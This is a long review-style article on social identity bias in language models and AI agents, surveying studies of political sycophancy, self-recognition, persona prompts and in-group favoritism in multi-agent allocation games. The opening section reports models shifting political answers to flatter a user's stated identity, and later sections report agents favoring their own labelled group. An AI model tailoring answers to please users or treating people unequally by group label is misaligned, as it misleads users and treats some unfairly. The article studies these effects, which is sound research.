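For politics, just stating an identity can change a model's answers substantially. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican,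 I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to between 14% and 43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%, and one from a university researcher changed it by at most 5 percentage points from the original share.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the conservative statement mattered so much more than the progressive one because the models already assumed a left-leaning asker. When asked to describe the person behind an unsigned questionnaire, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. They also identified the Democrats' preferred answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, the models infer the asker's identity from the form of the questions,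 and a stated identity then replaces the inferred one.

The evidence for the inferred asker is weaker. A model's report of what someone wants to hear may repeat the answer it would have given anyway. There is also less room to move left from 77% than to move right. And a model could misread "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The pattern was the same but smaller when the asker worked for a conservative or a progressive think tank, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

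The experiment varied only the user's stated identity. A direct comparison with identity shown through writing would require asking the same questions after a conversation in which the user sounded conservative but never named a party.

### Recognizing and preferring other models

A model can also learn that a writer is an AI from a label or from how it writes. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognize one another from a single response. Nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) produced math solutions, summaries and other texts, and models then tried to name the family that produced each one. They were best at recognizing their own family, and many did so correctly over 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that models reliably recognize members of their own family.

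The models may have recognized very little and mostly guessed their own family's name, a simpler explanation that fits the F1 scores. A model that always names its own family finds all of that family's texts, so its recall is perfect. If its family wrote two-ninths of the texts, its precision is 2/9 and its F1 score is 4/11, or 0.36. On math, the own-family scores were 0.37 for GPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.33 for Llama. Mistral had only one of the nine models, so the same habit would score 0.20, and it scored 0.21. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent self-recognition.

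Telling models who their partner was had clearer effects. When a model writing explanations of math problems was told which model would solve them, the accuracy of weaker solvers rose by up to 10%. When models were told which model would judge their answers, most wrote answers that the judge preferred to those they had written without this information. DeepSeek was an exception, and did worse when told that another DeepSeek model would judge its answers.

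A model may respond to AI-written text without recognizing it as AI-written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two unlabeled descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from the public data. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

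That could be favoritism toward AI as a group or a preference for a certain kind of prose. Żatuchin tested more narrowly whether each model preferred its own text more than expected from that text's general appeal and the model's general preference for AI prose. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the design had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points. The models therefore shared a preference for AI prose but showed no detectable additional preference for their own writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. Results may differ in other settings. University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) describes research suggesting that hiring models may prefer résumés written by the same model.

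Labeling a passage as AI-written can make models less likely to choose it, whereas Laurito and colleagues' models preferred AI writing when it was unlabeled. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 13 models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped. People shifted in the same direction, but less than half as far. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for a clean comparison, since human authorship plausibly matters more to literature than to a product listing. Adding true and false labels to Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions would show whether the label or the task made the difference.

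The wording of the label matters too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models rated sets of story elements that models had picked from a shared list, which removed any differences in prose style. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another language model's raised its average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had picked it. Without labels, models gave their own sets no advantage, once the researchers had adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, and had excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The ratings thus responded to the label but not to behavioral evidence of authorship, even though the sets contained such evidence. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a set 50.7% of the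 time, against 10% by chance.

### What a persona adds

A persona instruction, such as "You are a conservative Republican", declares a group without supplying any of the behavior that would normally reveal membership. A real Republican's posts, arguments and votes also show what kind of Republican they are. A model given a persona has to infer those details from what it associates with the label, so at most it can produce a typical member, and possibly a stereotype. It may not produce even a typical member, since in Robbani's study of Mistral-7B, changing the whole identity in the prompt barely moved the model's predictions toward the new group's real answers.

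Persona experiments therefore test what a model associates with a label and how readily it acts on those associations. They can't show whether the model would recognize a group member from behavior, or how it would respond to an unusual member. Törnberg and Schimmel's test of declared user identity has the same limitation, because the declared conservative asks every question in exactly the same words as the declared progressive. An experimenter could add behavior by giving the model a set of posts as its own past writing, without naming a party, and comparing its answers with those it gives when told only the party label. Another version could pair the label with the other party's posts.

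A persona also makes the model a member of a group instead of an observer, which gives it a side to favor. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all base models showed in-group favoritism when completing sentences beginning "We are".

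## Does a label alone make an agent favor its group?

The words "we" and "they" are about the most minimal group labels a prompt can contain. Hu and colleagues collected 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from each of 77 models, and a separate classifier rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the 56 models prompted with only those opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Models further trained to follow instructions or suit human preferences tended to show weaker biases.

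The bias probably comes from the training text. Four large collections of web text showed the same pattern, with figures of 68% and 70%. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and BLOOM models further on tweets by US partisans, the models' figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. In a small GPT-2 model, leaving out the tweets' positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences kept the bias near or below its original level. So a model may complete sentences this way because people write this way, and still favor nobody when making a decision. The models are also old, since Hu and colleagues first posted the work in October 2023. Later experiments put models in a group and had them choose how to treat others.

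### Visible and hidden labels over 500 turns

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated societies of 20 agents, ten labeled Kappa and ten labeled Tilon. All the agents in a society ran on the same model, one of six with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticize or offer an alliance.

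Each agent also had a trust score for every other agent. The scores started at 0.5, and a fixed rule updated them after each action. A compliment added 0.15 to the actor's trust in the partner and to the partner's trust in the actor, cooperation added 0.20 to both, and criticism subtracted 0.15. A neutral reply changed nothing. Lee measured an agent's bias as its average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other:

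$$\text{bias}_i=\frac{1}{|I_i|}\sum_{j\in I_i}t_{ij}-\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i}t_{ij}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s trust in agent $j$, $I_i$ is the set of nine other agents in $i$'s group, and $O_i$ is the set of ten agents in the other group. For example, when labels were visible, agents running on Falcon 3 10B ended with an average trust of 0.670 in their own group and 0.624 in the other, a bias of 0.046.

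The average bias ranged from 0.014 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.100 for Qwen3 8B when the prompts showed the partners' labels, but was within 0.008 of zero for every model when the prompts hid them. A result near zero was expected without labels, because the agents couldn't tell who was in their group. Since only the labels' visibility changed, the labels must have caused the bias.

The trust figures are hard to interpret outside the simulation because each of the 190 possible pairs of agents met only 2.6 times on average, and the bias was still growing at turn 500. The agents' choices are easier to interpret. With labels visible, Llama 3.1 8B complimented in-group partners 11.9 percentage points more often than out-group partners, and Qwen3 gave out-group partners a neutral reply 30.1 points more often. Lee also estimated how such gaps build up into trust, but applied to Llama's gap, that estimate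 gives a bias of about 0.14, more than four times what the simulation produced.

These runs isolate the label only briefly, because every prompt also listed the agent's current trust in all 19 peers. If the label leads a Kappa agent to compliment other Kappas early on, its later prompts show higher scores for Kappas. By then it could favor them because of the label, the scores or both. In one example Lee gives, a Qwen3 agent with equal trust (0.50) in two partners greeted the out-group one neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the in-group one. That fits a direct effect of the label, but it is a single pair of choices by a model whose output is partly random. Analyzing only the first few turns of each run, before the scores diverge, would be more convincing.

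In the main runs, a prompt could show group labels up to 21 times, mostly in the list of trust scores. A further condition reduced the mixing somewhat by removing the labels from the list and leaving only two in the header, the agent's own and its current partner's. From 34% (Llama) to 80% (Mistral NeMo 12B) of the bias remained. Lee concludes that two mentions are enough to trigger the bias and that repetition amplifies it. But removing the labels may also have reduced the bias because agents could no longer see from the list that they trusted Kappas more than Tilons overall.

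Lee also repeated the experiment while recording the agents' stated reasons. The agents mentioned a group in their reasons on 7% to 31% of turns when labels were visible, and on about 1% or fewer when they were hidden. Qwen3, for example, explained a neutral reply to an outsider with "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", although nothing in the prompt described the groups as rivals. Lee takes the reasons as evidence that the agents deliberately sorted others by group. However, the output format put the reason after the action, so the agents may have been justifying choices they had already made.

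The bias fell in four of the six models when the agents were told outright that the groups competed. In three of those four, the agents began complimenting almost everyone, which left little room for favoritism.

### Counting actions misses who receives them

Someone checking the agents' logs could easily overlook this bias. No model criticized or gossiped more when labels became visible. No action's share of the total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points in Llama or 1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. The shifts were larger in Qwen3 (about 10 points, from compliments to cooperation) and Falcon (about 9 points, from compliments to neutral replies), but neither looks hostile.

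The totals don't show whether an agent favors its group. Suppose, using invented numbers close to Llama's, that an agent compliments 91% of its in-group partners and 80% of its out-group partners. Its partners are split almost evenly between the groups, so it compliments about 85% of them overall, the same total as an agent that compliments 85% of each group. Only a table that breaks the actions down by the recipient's group shows the difference.

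An auditor can easily make that table if the log records each recipient and the auditor knows everyone's group. Only audits that ignore the recipients would miss the bias, although Lee describes it as invisible to standard audits of action logs. A search for hostile acts would still have found nothing here, because the agents mostly disfavored outsiders by being less warm to them.

### A single choice with no history

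*Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were sorted into arbitrary groups and made a single allocation. The agents favored their own group, and members of a minority did so more strongly. They had no past interactions on which to build trust, so they can only have been responding to the labels and the way the task presented them.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed Tajfel's method more closely. They randomly divided 64 GPT-4o mini agents, each playing a student, into two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 columns of payoffs for two other students. In one version, column 1 gave the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave each of them 12, and column 13 gave the first 7 and the second 18. The agent received nothing from its own choice, and the recipients didn't know who had made it.

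When both students came from the same group, the average choice in this version was close to the middle, at 6.8 or 6.9. When the first student belonged to the agent's group and the second did not, the average fell to 4.2, close to column 4, which gives the in-group student 15 points and the outsider 9. The agents favored their group even when each extra point for the in-group student took about two from the outsider; the average choice was then 4.7. The agents remembered earlier trials, and their favoritism grew as the experiment went on, so part of these averages may come from agents repeating their past choices.

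The favoritism disappeared when all 64 agents formed one group and the prompt told them that everyone in the other group was human. The averages for mixed pairs returned to between 6.7 and 7.0, about the same as for pairs from a single group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating humans well that models learn in training. They also found that the restraint depended on the agent believing that the other party was human.

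"Human" is not an arbitrary label, so this second setting no longer tests a minimal group. But it does count against Lee's prediction that, because models have learned associations with socially meaningful labels, those labels will produce more bias than "Kappa" and "Tilon". In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a meaningful label removed the bias, presumably because the model had learned how to treat humans.

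Models can also refuse to take part. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal-group task to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. One version used the textbook groups, people who prefer the painter Klee and people who prefer Kandinsky. In that version, naming the experiment in the prompt raised the share of trials in which the model refused to allocate points from 14.4% to 23.8%. With nonsense groups assigned by coin flip, naming the experiment cut refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%.

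When the prompt named the experiment and the model answered, its favoritism was modest. On a ten-point scale, it was 2.2 to 2.5 points for the painter groups and 1.3 to 1.5 for the nonsense groups, with no persona or an agreeable one. The larger figure for the painters could reflect recall of how participants in the famous experiment behaved, if the model's training data included accounts of it. But the model refused at different rates in the two versions, so the remaining answers may not be comparable. Bose therefore regards the refusals as the main finding.

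### Adding a cost

In all the published one-shot studies that Chen knew of, deciders lost no points by giving them to others. Chen's experiment tested whether that matters. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, and Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that none carried any meaning. The agents played ten rounds of the sharing game, always with one recipient from their own group and one from the other. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, each in a separate call so that one could not influence the next.

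The decisions came in matched pairs that differed in only one respect. To measure the label effect, Chen withheld the record of the ten rounds and offered the agent the same two candidates with and without their labels:

$$\text{label effect}=\text{favoritism}_{\text{labels shown, no history}}-\text{favoritism}_{\text{labels hidden, no history}}$$

This test isolates the label's effect better than Lee's simulation does, because it has no trust score or remembered gift that could also influence the agent.

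Chen ran the decisions in two versions. In the costless task, the prompt included the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the stake task, the agent could keep points for itself instead of giving them away. Fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models did both tasks, with eight societies for each model and task. The table lists the results for ten of the models, in points out of ten.

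| Model | Label effect, costless task | Label effect, stake task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| o4-mini | 8.18 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless task. The effect shrank in all twelve when the models could keep points, and the median effect fell from between 6 and 7 points to about 2.

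Chen then took the prompt in which GPT-4.1 mini could not keep any points and changed it one phrase at a time. With the original wording, the model gave all ten points to one candidate in 54% to 58% of its choices. Deleting only the words "you receive nothing either way" reduced that to 25%. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. The deletion is especially informative because it left the model's incentives unchanged, since the model could still give points only to the two candidates.

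Other small changes in wording also shifted the label effect, which varied by 3 to 5 points across four versions of the costless prompt. Writing "team" instead of "group" pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum of ten. In the stake task, the label effect stayed small with every wording, typically varying by about 1.2 points. A single figure from a costless task is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model favors its group in general.

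GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in the costless task, so they showed no label effect. This differs from a 2024 study by Leng and Yuan, which Chen cites as finding that the effect grows with a model's capability. An even split doesn't prove that a model ignores groups, because it may divide things equally when it has no other information about the candidates. Astra and Sonnet did favor their own group after reading scripted histories in which its members favored one another.

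### What does a costless choice measure?

A costless choice can make a very slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose an agent values a point for itself at 1, a point for an in-group member at 0.31 and a point for an outsider at 0.30. If it keeps $k$ points, gives $a$ to the in-group member and gives $b$ to the outsider, the total value to it is

$$k+0.31a+0.30b,\qquad k+a+b=10.$$

In the costless task, $k$ must be zero, so the agent does best by giving all ten points to the in-group member, and its favoritism is 10, the maximum. In the stake task, the same preferences lead it to keep everything, so its favoritism is 0. The models didn't behave this mechanically, and many of their choices gave something to both candidates. But the example shows that a large effect in the costless task may reveal which group an agent prefers without showing how much it cares.

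It also shows that the drop in favoritism when agents have a stake doesn't mean the preference was never there. Part of the drop is arithmetic, though Chen describes the label effect as largely an artifact of the task without a stake. An agent that keeps points has fewer left to distribute unequally. Without a history, most of the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps eight and gives the other two to its own group has a favoritism of only 2, even though the outsider got nothing.

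For GPT-4.1 mini, this arithmetic accounts for much of the change. In the phrase test, it kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6. If it favored neither candidate when labels were hidden, the in-group candidate received about 4.3 of the six points it gave away, or 72%. In the costless task, an effect of 6.23 means the in-group candidate received about 8.1 of ten points, or 81%. The label's influence fell only modestly as a share of the points given. Chen describes the division of the remaining six points as almost even, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 2.6. Publishing each model's in-group share in the condition without a history would show how much of the drop reflects weaker favoritism.

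The two explanations are compatible. The phrase test shows that the no-stakes wording itself encouraged extreme splits, before any points were at stake. When a prompt tells a model that it gains nothing and that the candidates differ only by group, the model may conclude that it is supposed to decide by group. Tajfel's participants also had no personal stake in their allocations, so a no-stakes task matches the human experiment it imitates, but it can't show how much a label matters compared with anything else the decider might care about.

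A language model can't spend its points, and the option to keep them may work mainly as a hint that the task is about self-interest. In GPT-4.1 mini, raising the number of coins from 4 to 100 left the effects proportionally about the same, so having the option seems to matter more than the amount. A version in which the agent could throw points away, benefiting nobody, would help separate the effect of giving up points it could have kept from the effect of having a third option.

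Lee's simulation also limited generosity in one condition, but without making it a sacrifice in Chen's sense. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns, while compliments remained unlimited and agents gained nothing by holding back a cooperative act. Under this limit, the bias did not increase significantly in any model, and in Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062.

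Many of the decisions that people hand to agents are closer to the task without a stake. An agent that picks a contractor for its user, or passes a job to one of two other agents, usually gives up nothing whichever it chooses. A label could then tip the choice if the candidates looked equally good. But they rarely look identical, because the agent knows something about their prices, skills or past behavior. Chen's stake task adds self-interest but none of these differences between candidates. In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, restoring the ten-round history to the stake task added more favoritism than the label alone had produced.

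## Does a group's observed behavior outweigh its label?

To find out how much an agent's favoritism depends on what it has seen, Chen measures the history effect, the favoritism that past interaction adds when the label is visible throughout:

$$\text{history effect}=\text{favoritism}_{\text{labels shown, full history}}-\text{favoritism}_{\text{labels shown, no history}}$$

The history is the agent's log, which after ten rounds has about thirty entries recording what the agent gave, what it received and which group everyone belongs to. In the stake task, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points out of ten on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. For GPT-4.1, the label alone produced 1.55 points of favoritism and the history added 4.76. The four models below that range were GPT-4o (2.45), GPT-4o mini (0.73), GPT-6 Astra (0.07) and GPT-4.1 nano (0.01). Astra is one of the 13 models whose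 history effect exceeded their label effect, but only because its label effect was 0.01.

In the costless task, the label alone often produced the maximum effect, so history could not add to it. GPT-5.6 Terra had a label effect of 9.57 and a history effect of 0.43 in that task, compared with 2.25 and 7.75 in the stake task. The two effects add up to the maximum of 10 in each task, so Terra gave everything to its own group once it had a history.

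Some of the history effect comes from models giving away more points overall. Most models kept at most 2.8 of their ten points when they had a history, which was less than they kept without one. For example, an agent might at first keep eight points and give two to its own group, then give its group all ten after ten rounds. Its history effect would be 8, even though outsiders received nothing either time. The live game therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from favoring the group more and how much from giving more.

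The effect grew as Chen raised the number of rounds from 0 to 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suggests that agents were learning from the contents of the log. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, the effect was close to its maximum after two rounds (6.6 and 7.4), while for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 it was still growing between 10 and 20 rounds.

### The label extends the history to strangers

Chen also asked agents to divide points between two newcomers, one from each group. The log recorded only that the newcomers had joined and had not yet interacted with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect was 3.49 points toward newcomers, compared with 3.77 toward peers it had played with. Because the newcomers had no individual record, the agent must have used their labels to connect them to what it had seen other members do.

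An agent's own label matters in the same way. In another experiment, agents read continuations of their history in which they had moved to a different group, then divided points between two strangers, one labeled as a member of the old group and one as a member of the new. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents favored the stranger with the new label, by 9.8 points in Terra's case. The agents seem to have learned that members favor fellow members, and their current label determined whom they treated as a fellow member.

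The label by itself has a modest effect when something is at stake, but it has a large effect once the agent has seen how the groups behave. It would therefore be misleading to say that behavior simply outweighs the label.

Wording limits how far these results generalize. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. It stayed above 2 points under all four wordings on nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those. However, once they have a history, several of the stronger models give all the points they give away to their own group, which makes finer differences hard to measure. The models where such differences can be measured are mostly from the GPT-4 family, where wording matters most.

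### What happens when the group behaves differently?

In the live game, agents usually saw each group favor itself, so a preference for their own group would look the same as copying what they saw. Chen separated the two explanations by writing the ten-round histories instead of letting the agents generate them. In one script each group favors itself, in another everyone splits the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favors the other group. Two more scripts use the first history, but one shows the agent only its own past choices and the other shows only everyone else's. The agents then did the stake task with the candidates' labels hidden, although they could still look up each candidate's group in the log.

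| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Self-favoring, own choices only | Self-favoring, others' choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | 5.36 | 5.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | 6.33 | 8.43 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | 0.23 | 4.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | 1.61 | 3.63 |
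| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −0.28 | 0.65 |

If GPT-4.1 gave away all ten points every time, its figures would correspond to about 8.2 points for the in-group candidate and 1.8 for the out-group candidate after a history in which each group favored itself. After the even history, the split would be 5.4 to 4.6. After a history in which the model's own group favored the other, it would be 1.8 to 8.2, almost exactly the reverse of the first split.

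In all 15 OpenAI models, favoritism was positive in the first script (1.06 to 8.96), close to zero in the second (0.02 to 1.56) and negative in the third (−0.83 to −9.01). Greater generosity could make favoritism larger but not negative.

The symmetry is further evidence against a fixed attachment to the group. An agent with such an attachment should follow a history in which its group favors itself more readily than a history in which its group favors outsiders. The two responses differ in size by only 0.02 points for GPT-4.1, and by no more than 1.3 points for any OpenAI model. The even history is less informative here, because an agent with a mild preference for its own group might still copy the even splits.

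GPT-6 Astra's behavior in the live game is little evidence of what it would do among agents that already take sides. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, but when Chen gave it a history in which each group favored itself, its favoritism was 5.61. Astra agents stay even with one another because they start with even splits and then see each other continue them. Chen calls Astra "a pure conformist". Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows the same pattern. GPT-4o mini may be a milder case, since its label and history effects in the live game add up to only about 2.3 points, but its favoritism with the self-favoring history was 5.73.

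Claude Opus 5.5 conforms to its group in only one direction. It gave outsiders 3.23 points more than members of its own group after seeing its group do so, but it gave its own group only 0.83 points more after seeing its group favor its own members. Chen attributes this to a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. The source of that reluctance is unknown, and the evidence comes from eight societies of one model.

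### Conformity, habit or reciprocity?

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have observed their group do. But the last two columns of the table show that GPT-4.1 showed 5.36 points of favoritism after reading only its own past choices, so much of its behavior could be repetition of what it had apparently done before. Astra clearly wasn't repeating itself, since it showed only 0.23 points after reading its own choices and 4.96 after reading other agents' choices.

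Agents might also be repaying individuals. In the live game, an allocation appears only in the logs of the agents involved, so an agent learns about others mainly from what they gave it. A Blue whose group favors Blues has therefore received more from each Blue, and could be returning the favor without following any group norm. The test with strangers best addresses this, because the agent has received nothing from a newcomer. But the agent could still be reciprocating more broadly, rewarding all Blues because some of them were generous.

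Calling the pattern a social norm in the full sense would require evidence about what agents expect. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that the same cooperation can come from shared expectations, strategic incentives or simple imitation. They had 12 agents play a game in which each decides how much of ten points to contribute to a common pot. After each round, they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. On average, agents whose contribution fell short of either figure raised it in the next round. However, the questions themselves affected behavior. Agents saw their earlier answers when they made later decisions, and asking raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points.

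Chen could add the same two questions to the scripted histories. If an agent favors outsiders after seeing its group do so, but reports that members should split evenly, it is copying the group's behavior without treating it as a standard.

### Hidden labels and familiar names

Favoritism often remains after an experimenter removes the group labels, but this does not by itself show a lasting group bias, because an agent that has played ten rounds with A3 can still identify A3 as Blue from those rounds. Chen's alias control also removes this source of information by offering the agent the same two candidates under new random names, while the log still uses the old ones.

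With the labels hidden, renaming the candidates reduced favoritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Favoritism fell by 5.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 10 for Luna. With the labels visible, renaming made almost no difference on 11 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the rest. The favoritism that persisted without labels therefore came from recognition of particular individuals rather than group bias.

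The control shows how agents tell the candidates apart, but not why they favor one of them. Without names or labels, even a Blue agent that always wanted to favor its own group would score about zero, because it couldn't tell which candidate was Blue. The evidence against a fixed loyalty comes from the scripted histories, where agents could identify their own group's members and still favored the outsiders.

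Chen presents the alias control as a correction to earlier work, and miscites Lee as saying that standard audits miss favoritism that occurs without labels. Lee found essentially no bias when labels were hidden, and the bias that Lee says audits miss occurred when labels were visible.

The two results are consistent because Lee's agents in the hidden-label runs had never seen their peers' labels and so had no group memberships to remember, while Chen's agents had seen them for ten rounds. The criticism applies to any study that shows agents the labels first and hides them later. In practice, deleting a group field from an agent's final prompt won't make its decision blind to group if its memory still links names to groups.

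### Are the models reciting social psychology?

Language models have probably read about Tajfel's experiments and much of the research on conformity, so they could be reproducing what they know people do in such studies. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to a study in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and whole populations came to share one. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognized a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge, so the convergence in the study could reflect prior knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem is nearly intractable unless researchers control the training data or invent a game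 that no model has seen.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) provides some support for this worry. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had chosen even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's real preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers on human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies once models learn from them.

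Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the word game study, answer the objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that recognizing a game doesn't show that a model is reciting its outcome. In their experiments, small committed minorities overturned words that populations had settled on, a change that models following a memorized script toward consensus should have resisted. When the researchers asked models who they were playing against, every reply described a single opponent, whereas most published research on the game concerns populations.

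Chen's answer relies on the script in which the agent's group favors outsiders. A model repeating the textbook finding that people favor their own group would not favor the other group after seeing its own do so. All 15 models did, which is a good reply to that version of the objection. But textbooks also contain findings that people follow their group's norms and return favors, and a model repeating those findings would favor the other group too. A model could also be continuing the pattern in its log, as language models do with many kinds of text.

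Whether the behavior is borrowed matters to someone who wants to learn about human societies from simulated ones. Whatever its origin, the reversal is useful for predicting what an agent will do with a given history, because it shows that the contents of the log determine which group the agent favors.

### Do models read a group's record accurately?

An agent that acts on a group's past behavior also has to summarize that behavior correctly. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two fictional communities of animals. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of each group's acts were good. People and nine language models read all 39 statements and chose which group a new teammate should come from. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, while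 the models chose it 15% of the time on average, ranging from 4% for GPT-3.5 to 32% for Qwen2.5 14B. The gap was narrower when the groups were companies to invest in, where people chose the smaller one 40% of the time and models 31%.

Much of the preference for the larger group seems to come from the amount of evidence. GPT-4o chose the smaller group only 5% of the time in the main test, but 37% of the time when the researchers cut the larger group to the same number of statements. Asking models to think step by step reduced the preference but didn't remove it.

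*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes why preferring the larger group can be reasonable, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split between the groups as the correct result. An observer who starts out expecting worse behavior than the records show will raise its estimate more for the group with the larger record. Suppose the observer begins with the equivalent of one good act and one bad act for each group. It then estimates the share of good acts at 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but an observer that must choose one group and always takes the higher estimate will choose the larger every time.

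The same reasoning weakens a second result. Four of the models still preferred the larger group when its record was slightly worse, with 16 good acts out of 24 (66.7%) against the smaller group's 9 out of 13 (69.2%). They chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. An observer who started by assuming the equivalent of three good and three bad acts for each group would also choose the larger, because the estimates would then be 63.3% for the larger group and 63.2% for the smaller.

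The clearest sign that the models read the records imprecisely comes from a test in which each group's record listed 13 acts. One group had nine good acts and the other had seven, so the length of the record could not justify choosing the worse group. The same four models still chose it 20% to 39% of the time. They evidently used the proportions, but not reliably, unless they gave some good acts much more weight than others. Asking them to estimate each group's share of good acts before choosing would show whether they misread the records or chose on other grounds.

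Chen's main experiments largely avoid this problem, because the groups were the same size and every allocation went to one member of each. Records outside an experiment are rarely this balanced. An agent choosing between two departments could come to prefer the one that appears more often in its logs, even if both behave equally well.

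## When one member's record contradicts the group, which does the model follow?

Chen used another scripted history to test how the agent treats individuals who behave differently from their group. Over ten rounds, each group favored its own members, but one member of the agent's group gave the agent only 0 to 2 points out of ten every time, while one outsider gave it 8 to 10. The agent then divided points between these two in the stake task, with their labels hidden.

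On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group. They did the reverse on the other four, which Chen calls the smallest. The table compares these results with those from the history in which each group favored itself and neither candidate was an exception.

| Model | Favoritism, no exceptions | Favoritism, stingy member and generous outsider | Change |
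|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 4.31 | −1.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.56 | 3.77 | −2.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.73 | 2.11 | −3.62 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.64 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | −1.27 | −7.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −1.62 | −8.04 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.43 | −2.81 | −9.24 |
| o4-mini | 5.80 | −4.22 | −10.02 |
| o3 | 7.05 | −7.45 | −14.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −7.51 | −13.12 |
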